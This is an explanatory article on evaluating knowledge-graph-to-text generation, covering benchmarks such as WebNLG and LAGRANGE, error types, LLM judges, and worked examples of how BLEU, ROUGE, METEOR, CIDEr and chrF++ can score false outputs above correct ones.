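# Text-overlap metrics and LLM judges in the evaluation of graph-to-text generation

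## Graph-to-text generation and what counts as a correct output

Graph-to-text generation, also called KG-to-text, turns the facts in a knowledge graph into ordinary sentences. A knowledge graph stores facts as a network in which the points are people, places and things, and each labelled link between two points is a fact. Two large public examples are DBpedia, which is drawn from Wikipedia's structured data, and Wikidata, which volunteers edit directly. Generating text from such graphs makes their contents readable to people who cannot query a database, and helps with question answering and summarisation.

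Each fact in the graph is a triple made up of a subject, a relation and an object. Wang, Devasier and Li (2026), in *What Gets Unmasked First?*, define the task as turning a set of triples into a text that conveys their information accurately and completely. Accuracy corresponds to faithfulness, the degree to which the text says only what the graph supports and says it correctly. Completeness corresponds to coverage, the share of the graph's triples that the text expresses.

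### One graph, two correct texts

Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, give the example of a small graph about binignit, a Filipino dessert:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Binignit | main ingredients | Sago |
| Binignit | ingredient | Sweet potato |
| Sweet potato | order | Solanales |
| Sweet potato | division | Flowering plant |

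A language model reads a sequence of text, so someone has to flatten the graph into a line first. This step is called linearisation. Wang and colleagues write each triple in brackets, which for this graph gives:

`[Binignit, main ingredients, Sago] [Binignit, ingredient, Sweet potato] [Sweet potato, order, Solanales] [Sweet potato, division, Flowering plant]`

The order of the triples carries no meaning. Priyanka and colleagues put a short marker before each subject, relation and object. When they gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini triples in this format with only an instruction to generate text, the model sometimes treated the markers as names and wrote about "Entity H". A longer prompt that explained the format fixed the problem.

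One human-written text for the binignit graph begins "Sago and Sweet potato are ingredients in Binignit" and then places sweet potato in "the Solanales order of flowering plants". With the longer prompt, GPT-5-mini generated "Binignit includes sago as a main ingredient and sweet potato as an ingredient", and then described sweet potato as "a flowering plant in the order Solanales". Both are correct on any ordinary reading. The model's version is, if anything, closer to the graph, because it keeps the distinction between a main ingredient and an ingredient, which the human writer dropped. But most evaluations score the output against the human text, called the reference, and the two texts share few sequences of words.

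This variety is inherent in the task, because the graph does not specify how to word or arrange its facts. *The WebNLG Challenge* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) shows how one relation can take several forms: a triple giving someone's nationality as USA can be worded with "nationality" or as "is American", and the relation "country" can be expressed by the preposition "in". A writer also decides which facts to put in one sentence and where to replace a name with a pronoun. Three triples about John E Blaha's birth date, birthplace and job as a fighter pilot fit into one sentence that names him once, or into three short ones. Gardent's *Verbalising Knowledge Graphs into Multiple Languages* lists this underspecified input among the main difficulties of the task.

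### The main benchmarks

WebNLG, the standard test, pairs sets of one to seven DBpedia triples with texts written by crowdworkers. The 2017 version that Gardent and colleagues describe has 25,298 graph-text pairs from 15 categories, such as Astronaut, Airport and Food. About half of its test set comes from categories absent from the training data. In *The 2020 Bilingual, Bi-Directional WebNLG+ Shared Task*, Castro Ferreira, Gardent and colleagues (2020) enlarged the collection and wrote a new English test set of 1,779 graphs, with an average of 2.89 references per graph. They also corrected misspellings in around 5,600 of the older texts and added missing facts to some. Such errors in the references would count against a system even when its output was correct.

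*DART* (Nan, Radev and colleagues, 2020) covers more subjects. It contains 82,191 pairs of graphs and texts, some of them from Wikipedia tables. Annotators marked which column of a table depends on which, so that a row about the Amsterdam Admirals yields the triple (Amsterdam Admirals, stadium, Olympisch Stadion). Other pairs began as questions with known answers, which a program rewrote as statements such as "Greece held its last Summer Olympics in 2004". These two sources supply only about 12,000 pairs. The rest come from WebNLG 2017 and Cleaned E2E, a collection of restaurant descriptions. Because DART includes WebNLG data, good results on both datasets are not fully independent evidence of a system's quality.

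LAGRANGE is far larger and was built by software. In *Construction of Paired Knowledge Graph-Text Datasets Informed by Cyclic Evaluation*, Mousavi, Zhan and colleagues (2023) paired 3 million Wikipedia sentences with 12.3 million Wikidata triples. For each sentence, their program collected triples about the page's subject whose objects also appeared in the sentence, then added triples about those objects. A model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another removed triples that the sentence did not support. The program next discarded sentences that were too long for their number of triples, and a text-to-graph model added triples that the search had missed. Wang and colleagues use LAGRANGE to test how systems trained on WebNLG perform on unfamiliar material.

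### References that do not match their graphs

The filtering in LAGRANGE addresses a fault in earlier corpora. TeKGen, which also pairs Wikidata with Wikipedia, matches a triple to a sentence when the triple's object appears in it, without checking that the sentence expresses the relation. Wikidata also lacks many of the facts that Wikipedia sentences contain. In an example from Mousavi and colleagues, a sentence about the band Kittie presents Morgan Lander as lead vocalist and guitarist and Tanya Candler as bassist, but TeKGen pairs it with only one triple, (Kittie, has part, Morgan Lander).

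A system given that triple might write that Morgan Lander is a member of Kittie. This output is correct and complete, but it shares little with the reference beyond the two names. To match the reference, the system would have to add a bassist, which the triple doesn't mention.

Priyanka and colleagues cite estimates of how often the text and graph don't match. TeKGen has on average 0.84 hallucinated entities and 0.92 hallucinated relations per pair, meaning ones with no basis in the graph. In GenWiki, another automatically aligned corpus, the texts leave 58.1% of the triples unused, and 65.1% of the text cannot be guessed from the graph. LAGRANGE is better aligned, but Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that some triples and phrases are still misaligned. Its six triples for a sentence about the 2009 CAF Champions League, an African football tournament, omit the sentence's main point, that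 this was the 45th edition. A low score on LAGRANGE can therefore reflect a fault in the reference.

Bad pairs also make the systems trained on them worse. Mousavi and colleagues tested this by randomly inserting, deleting and replacing triples in WebNLG. At the highest noise level, 50%, the share of a text-to-graph model's extracted triples that were correct fell from 90% to just under 84%. The graph-to-text model also produced worse text.

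### How an output can be wrong

The sentences in this table are invented, and each gets the binignit graph wrong in a different way.

| Error | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Binignit contains sago, its main ingredient, and sweet potato." | Both facts about the sweet potato's classification are missing |
| Unsupported addition | "Binignit is a dessert from the Philippines." | No triple states this |
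| Corrupted name or value | "Sweet potato belongs to the order Solanaceae." | The graph has Solanales |
| Reversed relation | "Binignit is an ingredient of sweet potato." | Subject and object have changed places |
| Contradicted relation | "Binignit is made without sago." | The graph has the opposite |

An addition that the graph does not support counts as an error even when it is true, as the one in the table is. A system that adds true facts from memory will add false ones the same way, and a reader who has only the text cannot tell which facts came from the graph.

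Additions are hard to distinguish from paraphrases. Priyanka and colleagues count it as an addition when a text renders the relation "language" as "official language", or "club" as "plays for", because the new wording means more than the original. Some people would accept "plays for" as a paraphrase. Evaluators have to settle such cases before scoring, or two careful raters will give different answers.

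A text can state every fact correctly and still lack fluency, for instance by saying in one sentence that *Interior* is an 1895 play and in the next that it is a play in rhymed dialogue. In the 2020 WebNLG evaluation, Castro Ferreira and colleagues asked people to rate each text from 0 to 100 on five criteria. Three concern the content: whether the text covers all the relations in the data, whether it describes only those relations, and whether it gives the right subjects and objects. The other two, text structure and fluency, concern the writing. A template-based system from the Université de Montréal scored 95.2 for coverage, level with the human references at 95.4, but only 77.8 for fluency, compared with 89.8 for the references. Averaging all five criteria would have obscured this difference between coverage and fluency.

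### Comparing with references and comparing with the graph

Most automatic scores compare an output with its references. An overlap metric scores the words or characters they share. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it relies on the references being right and on a good output resembling one of them. The first condition fails for the Kittie pair and the second for the binignit output. Adding references helps only with the second condition, since two or three texts are a small sample of the possible wordings.

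The alternative is reference-free evaluation, which scores the output against the input graph. The rater can be a person, an LLM judge (a large language model prompted to rate, compare or check outputs) or a trained checker (a model trained specifically to detect mismatches between data and text). Priyanka and colleagues, for example, had LLM judges go through each graph triple by triple and decide whether the text described it, which measures coverage directly. They asked the judges separately about unsupported facts, incorrect names and values, and incorrect relations. Reference-free evaluation works for graphs that nobody has described in writing, but the rater must understand both the graph and the text, and any mistakes it makes become errors in the score.

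The choice of evaluation method can reverse a ranking. Wang and colleagues tested GAP, a system fine-tuned (trained further) on graph-text pairs from the WebNLG benchmark. GAP scored 66.3 on the overlap metric BLEU, while a fine-tuned LLaMA 3.3-70B, a much larger model from Meta, scored 57.6. But LLM judges that compared outputs in pairs ranked GAP among the worst systems because it omitted information and added unsupported content.

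### Precision, recall and correlation

Precision is the share of a system's output that is correct, and recall is the share of the content it should have expressed that appears in the output. One of the graphs in Priyanka and colleagues has four triples: asam pedas comes from the country Malaysia, asam pedas comes from the region Sumatra, Malaysia has Malaysian Malays as an ethnic group, and Sumatra has the Batak as an ethnic group. The fine-tuned T5-large system wrote that asam pedas is a dish from Sumatra and Malaysia and that the Batak are an ethnic group from Sumatra. It expressed three of the four triples, so its recall is 3/4. Its precision is 3/3, unless a strict rater objects that no triple contains the fact that asam pedas is a dish.

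Precision and recall also describe how well a judge finds errors. Human annotators found faithfulness errors in 14 of 110 outputs from T5-large. The LLM judge DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash flagged 21 outputs, of which 11 were among those 14, so its precision was 52% (11/21) and its recall was 79% (11/14). Neither figure is very informative alone, because a judge that flagged all 110 outputs would have perfect recall but a precision of 13%.

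Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no such relationship. Pearson correlation measures how close the paired scores lie to a straight line, while Spearman correlation uses only their ranks. If a metric gives four texts 10, 20, 30 and 40 and people give them 10, 20, 30 and 100, the Spearman correlation is exactly 1 and the Pearson correlation about 0.89. In the 2020 human ratings that Castro Ferreira and colleagues collected, fluency had a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with text structure and 0.49 with coverage. Scores can correlate perfectly without agreeing, as when a metric is always 20 points too low.

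The correlation also depends on whether researchers use scores for single outputs or each system's average score. Averaging over hundreds of outputs cancels much of the random error, so a metric that is unreliable on any one sentence may still rank systems correctly. But an evaluation usually includes only a handful of systems, and one or two very poor ones can produce a high correlation by themselves.

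Priyanka and colleagues found that two LLM judges can agree closely on how systems rank but much less on individual outputs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash put six systems in the same order for faithfulness on WebNLG 2017, apart from one tie. The researchers also compared the judges' individual verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters after correcting for chance and equals 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was only 0.32 to 0.45 for the four prompted systems, which were general LLMs given instructions and a few examples but not trained on the benchmark. Someone could therefore have used either judge to choose among the six systems, but the choice of judge would often have changed which sentences they held back as faulty before publication.

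## How the five overlap metrics compute a score

One of the graphs in Priyanka and colleagues has a single triple, (Austria, language, Austrian German), and three references:

1. In Austria, the language is Austrian German.
2. The language in Austria is Austrian German.
3. The spoken language of Austria is Austrian German.

GPT-5-mini generated the correct sentence "Austrian German is a language spoken in Austria." For comparison, the invented output "The language in Austria is Swiss German" copies the second reference but changes one word, which makes it false.

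| Metric | Correct output | False output |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, no smoothing | 0 | 59.5 |
| BLEU, exponential smoothing | 16.0 | 59.5 |
| ROUGE-1 (recall) | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| ROUGE-2 (recall) | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| METEOR, 2005 formula | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| METEOR, 2014 version | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| chrF++ | 65.3 | 73.4 |

In the table, BLEU and chrF++ run from 0 to 100 and the other metrics from 0 to 1, though papers use both scales. The table omits CIDEr, the fifth metric, because CIDEr needs the references of a whole test set. None of the metrics shown scores the correct output highest. The size of the gap in scores depends on what each metric counts and on settings that vary between software packages.

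### BLEU

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed BLEU in 2002 so that machine translation developers could test daily changes without waiting for human raters. BLEU starts from precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference.

Plain precision can be high even when the output is bad. If the references are "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat", the output "the the the the the the the" has a precision of 7/7, because "the" occurs in the references. BLEU therefore clips the count of each n-gram to the number of times it occurs in the reference where it appears most often. Here "the" occurs twice in the first reference and once in the second, so only two of the seven count and the precision falls to 2/7.

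BLEU repeats this for runs of one, two, three and four tokens, where a token is a word or a punctuation mark. For the Austria graph, the clipped precisions are:

| n-gram length | Correct output | False output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8/9 | 7/8 |
| 2 | 2/8 | 5/7 |
| 3 | 0/7 | 3/6 |
| 4 | 0/6 | 2/5 |

BLEU pools the references, so an output's n-grams can match any of them. In the correct output, "in" matches the second reference, "spoken" matches the third, and only "a" has no match. But the word order differs from that of the references, so only two word pairs match, "Austrian German" and "in Austria". In the false output, "Swiss" prevents a match only for the n-grams that contain it, and everything before it matches the second reference.

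The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions times a brevity penalty, BP:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference closest to it in length. Each output has a reference of the same length, so its penalty is 1. The false output's precisions multiply to 1/8, and the fourth root of that is 0.595. At least one of the correct output's precisions is zero, so their product is also zero.

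BLEU uses a brevity penalty in place of recall. Without it, the fragment "Austrian German." would have a perfect score, since every n-gram in it occurs in the references. The fragment has three tokens and the nearest reference has eight, so the penalty multiplies its score by 0.19. Papineni and colleagues rejected ordinary recall because each reference may use a different word for the same thing. An output such as "I always invariably perpetually do" contains more of the reference words than "I always do", but is worse.

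BLEU was designed for whole test sets. It sums the matches, the n-gram totals and the lengths c and r over all sentences before dividing. If a test set consisted of only the two Austria outputs, the precisions would be 15/17, 7/15, 3/13 and 2/11, and BLEU would be 36.3, even though one of the sentences scores 0 on its own. Papineni and colleagues expected zero precisions to be extremely rare in a test set of reasonable size. They also warned that scores for single sentences would often differ from human judgement. For example, a system that writes "East Asian economy" is penalised heavily if every reference has "economy of East Asia". They relied on such effects cancelling out when several translators write the references and all systems are scored against the same ones.

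Scoring a single sentence with BLEU requires replacing the zeros, which is called smoothing. SacreBLEU, a widely used scoring library, by default counts the first zero as half a match, the next as a quarter, and so on. The correct output's last two precisions become 1/14 and 1/24, and its score rises from 0 to 16.0. A second rule counts every zero as a tenth of a match and gives 8.5. A third adds one to the matches and to the total for every n-gram length above one. It gives the correct output 27.0, more than triple its score under the second rule, and raises the false output to 65.8.

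### ROUGE-N and ROUGE-L

BLEU divides the matches by the length of the output. Lin, in *ROUGE*, designed a family of metrics for summaries, where the usual worry is missing content, and so divided by the length of the reference instead:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{n-grams in the reference that the output matches}}{\text{all n-grams in the reference}}$$

When there are several references, Lin compares the output with each one separately and keeps the best score. The output therefore cannot get combined credit for words that match different references, as it can under BLEU.

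For the Austria graph, ROUGE-1, which counts single words, gives both outputs 6/7 against the second reference. The correct output lacks "the" and the false output lacks "Austrian", and ROUGE-1 weights the two words equally. ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of adjacent words, scores the false output higher, because it matches four of the reference's six pairs and the correct output matches two.

ROUGE-L has no fixed n-gram length. It looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, whether or not other words come between them. From its length it computes a recall R, a precision P and a weighted combination of the two:

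$$R = \frac{LCS}{\text{words in reference}}, \quad P = \frac{LCS}{\text{words in output}}, \quad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

The correct output shares "language in Austria" with the second reference, skipping over "spoken". These three words give an R of 3/7 and a P of 3/8, and with β = 1 the score is 0.40. "Austrian German" also occurs in both texts, but it comes at the start of one and the end of the other, and ROUGE-L counts only a single sequence. Lin acknowledges this weakness with the reference "police killed the gunman" and the output "the gunman police killed", for which ROUGE-L counts either "the gunman" or "police killed" but not both. The false Austria output has six words in the reference's order, so R and P are both 6/7.

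In the summarisation contests for which Lin developed ROUGE, β was so large that only recall counted, which would give the correct output a ROUGE-L score of 0.43. Lin's own package also leaves out each reference in turn, takes the best score among the rest, and averages the results. This makes machine scores comparable with those of human writers, who can only be scored against other people's texts. On the Austria graph, this procedure lowers ROUGE-L to 0.36 for the correct output and 0.79 for the false one.

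When a text has several sentences, ROUGE-L can treat the whole text as one sequence, or it can compare each reference sentence with every output sentence and combine the matched words. Stating the facts in a different sentence order lowers the score less under the second method.

### METEOR

Banerjee and Lavie (2005) designed METEOR to fix several faults they saw in BLEU. They argued that a brevity penalty is a poor substitute for recall, that longer n-grams measure word order only indirectly, and that a geometric mean makes single-sentence scores meaningless whenever one n-gram precision is zero.

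METEOR first pairs words in the output with words in a reference, using each word at most once. It pairs identical words, then words with the same stem, such as "computer" and "computers", and then words that the lexical database WordNet lists as synonyms. If several pairings are possible, it keeps the one with the most pairs and, among those, the one in which the fewest links between paired words cross. The Porter stemmer that METEOR uses leaves "Austria" and "Austrian" unchanged, so they do not match.

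From the number of matches come a precision P and a recall R, and a weighted mean that depends mostly on recall. METEOR then groups the matched words into chunks, a chunk being a run that is unbroken and in the same order in both texts. More chunks mean a larger penalty:

$$F_{mean} = \frac{10\,P\,R}{R + 9P}, \qquad \text{Penalty} = 0.5\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matches}}\right)^3$$

$$\text{METEOR} = F_{mean}\,(1 - \text{Penalty})$$

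Six of the eight words in the correct output match six of the seven in the second reference, which gives a mean of 0.845. The matches fall into four chunks, "Austrian German", "is", "language" and "in Austria", so the penalty is 0.5 × (4/6)³, or 0.15, and the score is 0.72. The false output also has six matches but only two chunks, "the language in Austria is" and "German", so it loses only 2% to the penalty and scores 0.84. Rearranging a sentence lowers the score much less here than under BLEU, because the penalty can remove at most half of the score. As with ROUGE, the highest score against any one reference is used.

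Later versions of METEOR changed the formula enough to give very different numbers. Denkowski and Lavie (2014) describe version 1.5 in *Meteor Universal*. This version also matches phrases that a table lists as paraphrases. For English, it gives partial credit of 0.6 for a shared stem and 0.8 for a synonym. Content words such as "Austrian" count three times as much as function words such as "the". Denkowski and Lavie fitted these weights to human rankings of translations. The penalty for English became 0.6 × (chunks/matches)^0.2, which is severe even when there are few chunks.

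Counting exact matches only, version 1.5 gives the correct output 0.40 and the false one 0.41. The scores are now almost equal because "Swiss" counts against the false output as a full content word, while the missing "the" lowers the correct output's score only slightly. Both scores are about half what they were because the penalty for two chunks among six matches has risen from 0.02 to 0.48.

### CIDEr

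METEOR 1.5 gives less weight to words on a list of function words, while CIDEr derives its weights from the test set. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed CIDEr to measure how close an image caption comes to what most people would write. In graph-to-text generation, each graph takes the place of an image.

For every n-gram k of one to four words, CIDEr computes a weight known as TF-IDF, the product of how frequent the n-gram is in the text and how rare it is across the test set:

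$$g_k = \frac{h_k}{\sum_l h_l}\,\log\frac{|I|}{d_k}$$

Here h_k is the number of times the n-gram occurs in the text, the sum is over all n-grams, |I| is the number of graphs, and d_k is the number of graphs whose references include the n-gram. An n-gram found in the references of every graph has a weight of zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

The weights of a text form a list of numbers, or vector. CIDEr compares the output's vector with that of each reference by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two have the same n-grams in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. It averages the result over all m references, and then over the four n-gram lengths:

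$$\text{CIDEr}_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos\!\big(g^n(\text{output}),\, g^n(\text{reference}_j)\big), \qquad \text{CIDEr} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\text{CIDEr}_n$$

Because of the first average, an output identical to one reference can still score below the maximum if the other references differ. This favours wording that most references share. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR penalise an output less for resembling only one reference.

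CIDEr can't score the Austria graph by itself, because every weight would be zero if that graph were the whole test set. Suppose instead that "the", "in", "is", "of" and "a" occur in the references of every graph, "language" and "spoken" in a tenth of them, and "Austria", "Austrian", "German" and "Swiss" in a hundredth each. The last four words then weigh twice as much as "language" and "spoken", and the function words weigh nothing. On single words, the correct output scores 0.98 and the false output 0.68, which is the right order. If all longer n-grams of the same length are equally rare, including them reverses the order, and the full scores are 0.31 for the correct output and 0.36 for the false one.

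CIDEr's weights come from the test set, so the same output can get a different score when someone evaluates, for example, only the graphs about airports instead of the full set.

Most software computes CIDEr-D, a variant that Vedantam and colleagues designed to be harder to game. It drops stemming, so wrong word forms no longer match, and it clips repeated n-grams as BLEU does. It also lowers the score when the output and the reference differ in length. A one-word difference multiplies the score by 0.99, and a ten-word difference multiplies it by 0.25. CIDEr-D then multiplies the score by 10, so it ranges from 0 to 10.

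### chrF++

The other four metrics treat "Austria" and "Austrian" as unrelated words, though they share seven letters. Counting characters captures this similarity. Machine Translate's online reference page *chrF* gives this as the reason for using characters, especially in languages where words take many forms. The original chrF of 2015 uses only character n-grams, and *CHRF ++* (Popović, 2017) adds word n-grams.

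The standard version of chrF++ uses character runs of one to six and word runs of one and two, eight kinds of n-gram in all. It computes a precision and a recall for each kind and averages them into a single P and a single R. The score combines the two, with β = 2 to favour recall:

$$\text{chrF++} = 100 \cdot \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Popović's script deletes the spaces before it collects the character runs, so the correct output becomes a string of 41 characters, "AustrianGermanisalanguagespokeninAustria." SacreBLEU uses the best-matching reference for each output, which here is the second, with 37 characters. The two strings share 35 single characters, for a precision of 35/41 and a recall of 35/37. The output has 36 six-character runs and the reference has 32, of which 16 match. Nearly all the longer matches come from three shared stretches: "AustrianGerman", "language"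 and "inAustria". Averaged over the eight kinds, P is 0.60 and R is 0.67, and the score is 65.3.

Moving a phrase lowers the score only slightly under this metric, because it breaks only the few n-grams that cross the phrase's edges. A wrong name also has little effect, because the rest of the sentence still matches. "Swiss" is 5 of the false output's 34 characters, and that output gets 73.4. The word n-grams widen the gap between the two outputs, since character n-grams alone would give 68.2 and 71.4.

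### Why published scores are hard to compare

All of these metrics depend on tokenisation, the way software divides a text into words and punctuation marks, although in chrF++ it affects only the word part. The next table gives BLEU scores, with SacreBLEU's smoothing, for the two Austria outputs under three common treatments of punctuation.

| Punctuation | Correct output | False output |
|---|---|---|
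| Separate tokens | 16.0 | 59.5 |
| Removed | 18.0 | 64.3 |
| Left attached to words | 8.3 | 64.3 |

In the last row, the full stop makes "Austria." a different token from "Austria" and "German." a different token from "German", which halves the correct output's score. The false output keeps the reference's word order, so its full stop is in the same place and doesn't lower its score.

Capital letters can have a similar effect. Papineni and colleagues ignored case, but SacreBLEU by default does not. Suppose the Austria graph had only its first reference, which opens with "In Austria". With case considered, the correct output scores 12.5 and the false one 12.3. With case ignored, the false output scores higher, at 17.5 to 15.5.

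This result depends heavily on the references. With all three, the false output leads by more than 40 points, and nearly all of that lead comes from the second. Extra references also generally raise scores. In a test by Papineni and colleagues, a human translator scored 25.7 against two references and 34.7 against four. In *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015), human-written image captions scored against other people's captions got a BLEU of 21.7 with five references and 47.1 with forty. A system's BLEU score on a dataset with one reference per graph is therefore a poor guide to its score on a dataset with three.

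Scores with the same name can also come from different formulas. Chen and colleagues set up a public scoring server because implementations of the metrics often differed. Their server removes punctuation, uses β = 1.2 for ROUGE-L, and takes the highest precision and the highest recall separately, even if they come from different references. The rouge-score package that Priyanka and colleagues used keeps β at 1. For METEOR they used NLTK, a language-processing library that uses the 2005 formula's settings by default. Their METEOR of 0.776 for T5-large on WebNLG 2017 is therefore not comparable with a figure from version 1.5, which gave the correct Austria output little more than half its 2005 score. They also averaged METEOR over sentences, while Banerjee and Lavie add up the matches over the whole test set before computing the score, as BLEU does.

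These differences can be as large as the gaps that papers report between systems. On DART, an earlier paper gave T5-large a BLEU of 50.7, while Priyanka and colleagues measured 47.9. On WebNLG 2017, the published chrF++ was 75.4 and theirs was 72.5. They also retrained the model, so the change in scoring software explains only part of the gap. Still, the 2.8-point drop on DART equals T5-large's lead there over Nemotron-3-Ultra, the best prompted system on that dataset. Comparing Nemotron's new score with T5-large's published one would double that lead.

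SacreBLEU addresses the problem for BLEU and chrF++. It takes untokenised text, applies a fixed tokenisation, and prints a line that records the number of references, case treatment, tokenisation, smoothing and software version. Two BLEU scores on the same test set are comparable if these lines match. SacreBLEU does not cover ROUGE, METEOR or CIDEr, so a paper that uses them has to name the package, version and settings. The safest way to compare systems is to obtain all their outputs and rescore them with the same software and references.

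## Why correct outputs lose points

Scoring every system with the same software removes differences between formulas, but a correct output can still score badly because its wording differs from the references. The Austria sentence is one case. The table gives five more, each scored against a single reference, and ends with a false output for comparison.

| Change | Reference | Output | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | chrF++ |
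|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation reworded | Jared Murillo is an American ballroom dancer. | Jared Murillo, a United States citizen, specializes in ballroom dance. | 7.3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 48.0 |
| Active to passive | Georgia labeled Russia's support an act of annexation. | Russia's support is being labeled an act of annexation by Georgia. | 27.9 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 75.8 |
| Two sentences merged | Sago and Sweet potato are ingredients in Binignit. Sweet potato belongs to… | Sago and Sweet potato, which belongs to…, are ingredients in Binignit. | 65.1 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 82.2 |
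| Date format | 66063 1998 RO1 has an epoch date of 4 November 2013. | …an epoch date of 2013-11-04. | 54.4 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 70.8 |
| Name variant | AmeriGas is in the United States. | AmeriGas is in the USA. | 45.5 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 59.3 |
| *False statement* | The chair is left of the table and green | The chair is left of the table and red | 86.3 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 86.4 |

The first output is real and comes from *Multilingual Verbalisation of Knowledge Graphs* (Song, Soto Martinez et al., 2025), which compared prompted and fine-tuned systems in nine languages. The Georgia sentences come from *A Human Evaluation of AMR-to-English Generation Systems* (Manning, Wein and Schneider, 2020), and the chair sentences from *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xue et al., 2025). The other three outputs are invented variations on real texts. The scores use SacreBLEU's smoothing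 for BLEU, β = 1 for ROUGE-L, and the 2005 formula for METEOR.

The false statement scores highest on every metric except METEOR, where it ties with the merged sentences and scores just below the passive one.

### Rewording, reordering and sentence breaks

Rewording the relation lowers scores more than any other change in the table. The graph gives Murillo's citizenship as United States and his dance style as ballroom dance, and the output states both. Song and colleagues report a BLEU of 7.35 for it, the lowest of any English output from their best prompted system on a new test set. Apart from the full stop, the output and the reference share only "Jared Murillo" and "ballroom". METEOR compares single words, so it cannot match "American" with "United States citizen", and its stemmer does not reduce "dancer" and "dance" to the same stem. Only chrF++ gives credit for the letters that "dancer"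 and "dance" share.

Many relations can also be stated in either direction. Liu and colleagues give the example of "The lamp is behind the sofa" and "The sofa is in front of the lamp". The second sentence has a BLEU of 8.3 against the first, less than a tenth of the score for the chair of the wrong colour. *FOLBench* (2026), a test suite that compares texts by their logical form, also describes BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and chrF as handling both equivalent phrasing and contradictions badly.

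Changing a sentence from active to passive mostly affects BLEU and ROUGE-L. The passive sentence about Georgia contains every word of its reference, so METEOR stays at 0.90, but only four of its eleven word pairs match. Reordering the facts has a similar effect on a larger scale. Seven triples can be ordered in 5,040 ways, and each reference uses one of them.

This is probably part of why scores fall as graphs grow. In tests by Wang and colleagues, LLaMA 3.3-70B, which they had not trained on WebNLG, had a BLEU of 64.4 on graphs with one triple and 43.4 on graphs with seven. LLaDA-8B, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned on WebNLG, fell only from 63.7 to 50.2. The fine-tuned model may have learned the order and sentence divisions that WebNLG's writers prefer. But larger graphs also lead to more omissions, and training may have reduced those too.

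Merging or splitting sentences lowers scores less, provided that the phrases inside them stay intact. In the binignit example, ROUGE-L drops most relative to the other metrics because the ingredients now come after the classification, and ROUGE-L counts only one sequence of matching words. Whether a system gains by writing short, separate statements depends on the references. Nikiforovskaya, Soto-Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning, Prompting and RAG for Knowledge Graph-to-Russian Text Generation*, had a model write one text per triple and then combine them. This raised BLEU from 8.8 to 18.2 on a new set of Wikidata graphs but lowered it on the five other test sets. They attribute the gain to the new set's references, which state facts one after another with little merging.

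### Dates, numbers and names

The graph for the asteroid 66063 1998 RO1 gives its epoch date as 2013-11-04, and the reference text writes it as 4 November 2013. An output that copies the date from the graph gets a BLEU score of 54.4, while one that says "5 November 2013", the wrong day in the reference's format, gets 73.5. The chrF++ scores are 70.8 for the copied date and 89.9 for the wrong one.

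The same happens with names. "AmeriGas is in the United Kingdom" is false, but it scores 64.3 BLEU, well above the 45.5 for "USA". Failing to match a long name lowers chrF++ especially, since "United States" makes up 12 of the reference's 28 characters. CIDEr, which the table again omits, probably penalises unmatched names and dates more than unmatched common words, because it gives rare words more weight.

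Some name variants are not safe to accept. When Song and colleagues asked for a Chinese text about ASL Airlines Belgium, one model called the company TNT, after its former name, TNT Airways. In French, the same model called the disease yaws "la gale" (scabies) instead of "le pian". Overlap metrics can't distinguish an old name for the same company from the name of a different disease.

A graph can also give a date with false precision. One LAGRANGE graph gives the year of the playwright Terence Rattigan's death as 1977-01-01, where the month and day are placeholders. In outputs printed by Wang and colleagues, LLaDA without fine-tuning wrote that Rattigan died in 1977. The fine-tuned version wrote "January 1, 1977", although he died in November. If the reference text also copied the placeholder, the false date would score higher than the correct year.

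### Other languages

Translation adds more choices about names. For a graph about the dancer Jonathan Roberts, the Chinese reference spells his name in Chinese characters. The output kept the Latin letters and used another word for ballroom dancing, and its BLEU was 3.63. A Russian reference left most of a conference's English title untranslated, while the output translated the title and scored 1.29. The output also mentioned the city and dates, which were part of the conference's full name in the graph.

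In languages with rich inflection, a name can have several correct forms. The Irish reference for a graph about Manila has "Mainile" in one place and "Mhainile" in another, because Irish changes the beginning of a word in some grammatical contexts. As with "Austria" and "Austrian", only chrF++ gives partial credit for the similarity, so it is the least harmful of the five metrics in these cases.

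But chrF++ also gives partial credit to words with the wrong ending. *Towards a Decomposable Metric for Explainable Evaluation of Text Generation from AMR* (2020) includes an output that preserves the meaning but has a badly inflected verb. The paper therefore scores meaning and grammatical form separately before combining the scores. A single overlap score can't distinguish a valid inflection from a grammatical mistake.

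### Specialised formats

Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) represents the meaning of a sentence as a graph. Researchers usually score text generated from an AMR graph against the one sentence the graph came from. But Manning and colleagues point out that AMR leaves out tense, number, definiteness and word order. Both Georgia sentences in the table therefore fit the same graph, and a system can't tell from the graph which one the writer used.

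*Multilingual AMR-to-Text Generation* (2020) tested how often correct outputs are worded differently from the reference. Native speakers rated each output for whether it kept the reference's meaning and for how far its wording differed. A large majority of outputs kept the meaning but used different wording. The paper concludes that BLEU only partly reflects the models' performance.

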